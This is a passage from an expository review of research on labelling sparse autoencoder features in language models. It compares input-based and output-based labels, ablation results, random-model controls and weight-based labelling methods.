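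For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and had it continue openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model then read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts the label matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

For SAEs trained on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, MaxAct labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. On the input test, MaxAct labels passed about 57% of the time, compared with 53% for labels that combined VocabProj and TokenChange. The combined labels came surprisingly close for labels written without any activating text, but MaxAct's own score is low for such an easy test.

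Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone. Adding VocabProj or TokenChange to the activating examples raised the input score to about 67%, and the best combinations scored about 66% on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that part of the input gain may come from longer labels, which give the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature. A label would not lose points on the input test for being too broad.

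They also read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels side by side for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on references to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

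Evidence from the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built up to 1,600 prompts for each from its VocabProj and TokenChange results. Among features from SAEs trained on hidden states, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those from SAEs trained on the output of the neuron layers. Of these activated features, 73% responded to a prompt containing only a start marker and one token. The default vocabulary scan tries every prompt of that form, so it should have found those features too.

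### How often the two ends differ

Liu and colleagues' agent, which wrote and tested labels for what activates a feature, also wrote labels for the feature's effect on the output. To score an output label, a language model judges which tokens fit it. The score is the share of the total rise in logits that comes from those tokens, minus a penalty for any whose logits fell. On 100 features, the agent's labels averaged 66.7% and TokenChange labels 27.8%. The agent could revise its labels to raise this score, and it used over 150 times as many tokens per feature, so the gap is a poor measure of the quality of the underlying evidence.

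For 215 of 250 features, the labels at both ends passed their tests. Liu and colleagues used a language model and their own review to sort these features by how the two labels were related.

| Relation | Share of the 215 features | What activates the feature | What the feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
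| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The last two rows add up to 70.7%, so most of the features had different meanings at the two ends. But the boundary between "same" and "related" is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues classed one feature that was active on legal citations and promoted "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as only "related", though many readers would call that the same topic. A looser definition of "same" would move some features into the first row.

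Many of the related pairs are also what we'd expect from a model that predicts the next word. A feature that is active on text about eligibility for a programme promotes "apply" and "file", which are likely to appear soon after. Someone who knew only the input label could have guessed those words, but would have found it harder to guess that a feature active on "alone" promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

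In the clearest example, a researcher who relied on the "progress" feature's input label might amplify the feature to make a model write about improvement and instead get more British spelling and vocabulary. Only about one in fourteen sampled features had this kind of mismatch, but the sample included only features with well-supported labels for both input and output.

### Removing a feature for one word

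We can be most confident in an input label when the feature is active on a single word and its variants. If an accurate input label were enough to predict a feature's effect, it should be enough for these features.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran 4,096 passages through each of several models, removed a single-token feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in the logit for the feature's own token. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activations from the same SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing a single-token feature lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features did.

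The features were chosen because their decoder directions closely matched one token's embedding, which made an effect on that token's logit more likely from the start. However, the effect remained significant in eight of nine settings when the comparison features had similarly close matches.

The effect was real but often small, and it varied with the kind of word:

| Kind of word | Average change in logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
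|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.52 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.07 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.06 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.03 | 9% |

A logit drop of 0.52 makes a token about 41% less likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same, while a drop of 0.06 makes it only about 6% less likely. So features labelled "the number 7" and "the word table" could have equally accurate labels but very different effects on the output.

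The effect also depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers changed the logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Removing an early feature caused more disruption in the layers after it. Neither kind of labelling experiment would reveal this, because the activation looks the same whether the feature feeds directly into the output or into twenty more layers.

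Results also varied between SAEs. After ablation, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features in the Llama Scope SAEs and 62% to 71% in the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2. These SAEs are for different language models, which could explain some of the gap. But Cho and colleagues also compared 627 pairs of features from two families of SAE, matched by token and model. Removing a feature from one family tended to affect later layers more than removing its counterpart from the other.

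A small effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature, since other features may carry the same information and make up for the loss. The measurement also covers only the logit for the feature's own token. The word "stop" seldom follows itself, so a feature for "stop" could strongly promote "crying" without much effect on the logit for "stop".

### Readable labels from untrained models

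Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a readable label is evidence that a model has learned to use a feature. If it is, features from a model that has learned nothing should not have readable labels. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE with Paulo and colleagues' method.

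In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. Labels for the resulting features scored close to chance, so the test can detect features with no pattern. Unlike the control, the random models kept a consistent vector for each token. Even random layers turn the same token into similar hidden states, which an SAE can learn to recognise.

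The features did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation in its top examples that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy is 0 for a feature active on one token and $\ln 8$ (about 2.1) for a feature whose activation is divided equally among eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random models, because most of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

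The labels can still be accurate. If a feature of a random model is active only on "stop", then "the word stop" is an accurate label for it. But the random model makes useless predictions, so an accurate label can't be evidence that a feature contributes to useful ones. The single-prompt method wouldn't help, since a vocabulary scan should also give a clean result for such a feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version, fixed the encoder directions at random values in another, and let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start in a third. They report a label score of 0.87 for these SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's output through SAE features, the partly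 random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this leaves plenty of room to learn. Still, the near tie on editing weakens the case for using a good score on an intervention test to settle whether an SAE has found the features that the model uses.

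### Labels without activating prompts

Since activations give an incomplete picture, some researchers derive labels from the weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every input token, which suggests what activates the feature. They also project its decoder direction onto the output tokens, as in VocabProj. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens were "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar words, so the feature is easy to label.

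The researchers counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. When they applied this test to the output tokens, an average of 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the test's cut-offs, and the researchers set each cut-off so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass it. How the share rose and fell across layers depended much less on the cut-offs.

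In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many encoder directions matched a clear group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions matched a group of output tokens. An early feature may therefore have a clear trigger but no direct effect on any recognisable set of words. The pattern was reversed in late layers, so a feature there may have a clear effect but no single-word trigger.

Ablation supported the output predictions. Liu and Deng removed 100 features per layer that had passed their test for a clear meaning and compared each with a feature of similar size that had not. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more.

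They also found features that affect attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws information from. Removing features that their analysis had linked strongly to attention changed the relevant attention more than removing comparison features did, with median ratios of at least 9. A label such as "the word if" might correctly describe when such a feature is active without showing that it affects attention.

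The method needs no corpus and no explainer, but it can describe only what single tokens can express. The "stop" feature's encoder direction would probably match the embedding of "stop". It would not match "don't" or "won't" in the same way, because information about those words reaches the hidden state at "stop" through attention. The method would therefore again produce the label "the word stop".

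*SAEVerbalizer*, by Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), can write labels in full phrases. It adds a feature's decoder direction to the hidden states of a language model prompted for an explanation, and the model writes the label. The researchers first train the model's later layers on up to 48,000 features paired with their Neuronpedia labels. After that, labelling a new feature requires only its decoder direction and a short fixed prompt.

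The best version used Gemma 3 27B and an SAE for layer 16. On new features chosen from the whole SAE, a language model judged that 52% of the labels agreed with Neuronpedia's, or 56% when Neuronpedia's labels had passed a stricter quality check. Agreement was 81% for a smaller group from the beginning of the SAE's list, where its training method tends to put the most important features. Without the extra training, fewer than 3% of the labels agreed. Agreement fell to about 25% for most features in layer 53, and to around 5% in the last layer tested in a model with 1 billion parameters.

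In some disagreements, the new label looks better. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label was "forever". "Forever" was always the most active token in the feature's top examples.

However, SAEVerbalizer's labels still depend on activating prompts, because it was trained on labels made from such prompts. It learns to predict a multi-prompt label from the decoder direction, so training doesn't reward it for describing an effect that such a label would miss. For the "progress" feature, the correct output in training would be "progress", with no mention of British English. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't establish that a label is correct.

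### Detecting a concept in text

An input label may be all a researcher needs. Someone who wants to find errors in code can use the feature that Templeton and colleagues identified, as long as it is active on most errors and on little else. The feature's effect on Claude's output doesn't matter for this purpose. The results on random models don't matter either, since a feature can reliably detect a word even if the model never learned to use the feature.

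I think this reply is right. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a feature can be a useful predictor even if the model itself doesn't use it. The label still has to predict activations on the kind of text where the detector will run. The survey also recommends comparing the feature with a classifier trained directly on the model's hidden states, which may do the same job better.

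Steering also requires evidence from the output. Liu and colleagues took 500 concept-feature pairs from an existing steering benchmark and had a language model use the features' input and output labels to choose the promising ones. Across different levels of strictness, the chosen pairs scored 23% higher on average than the full set.
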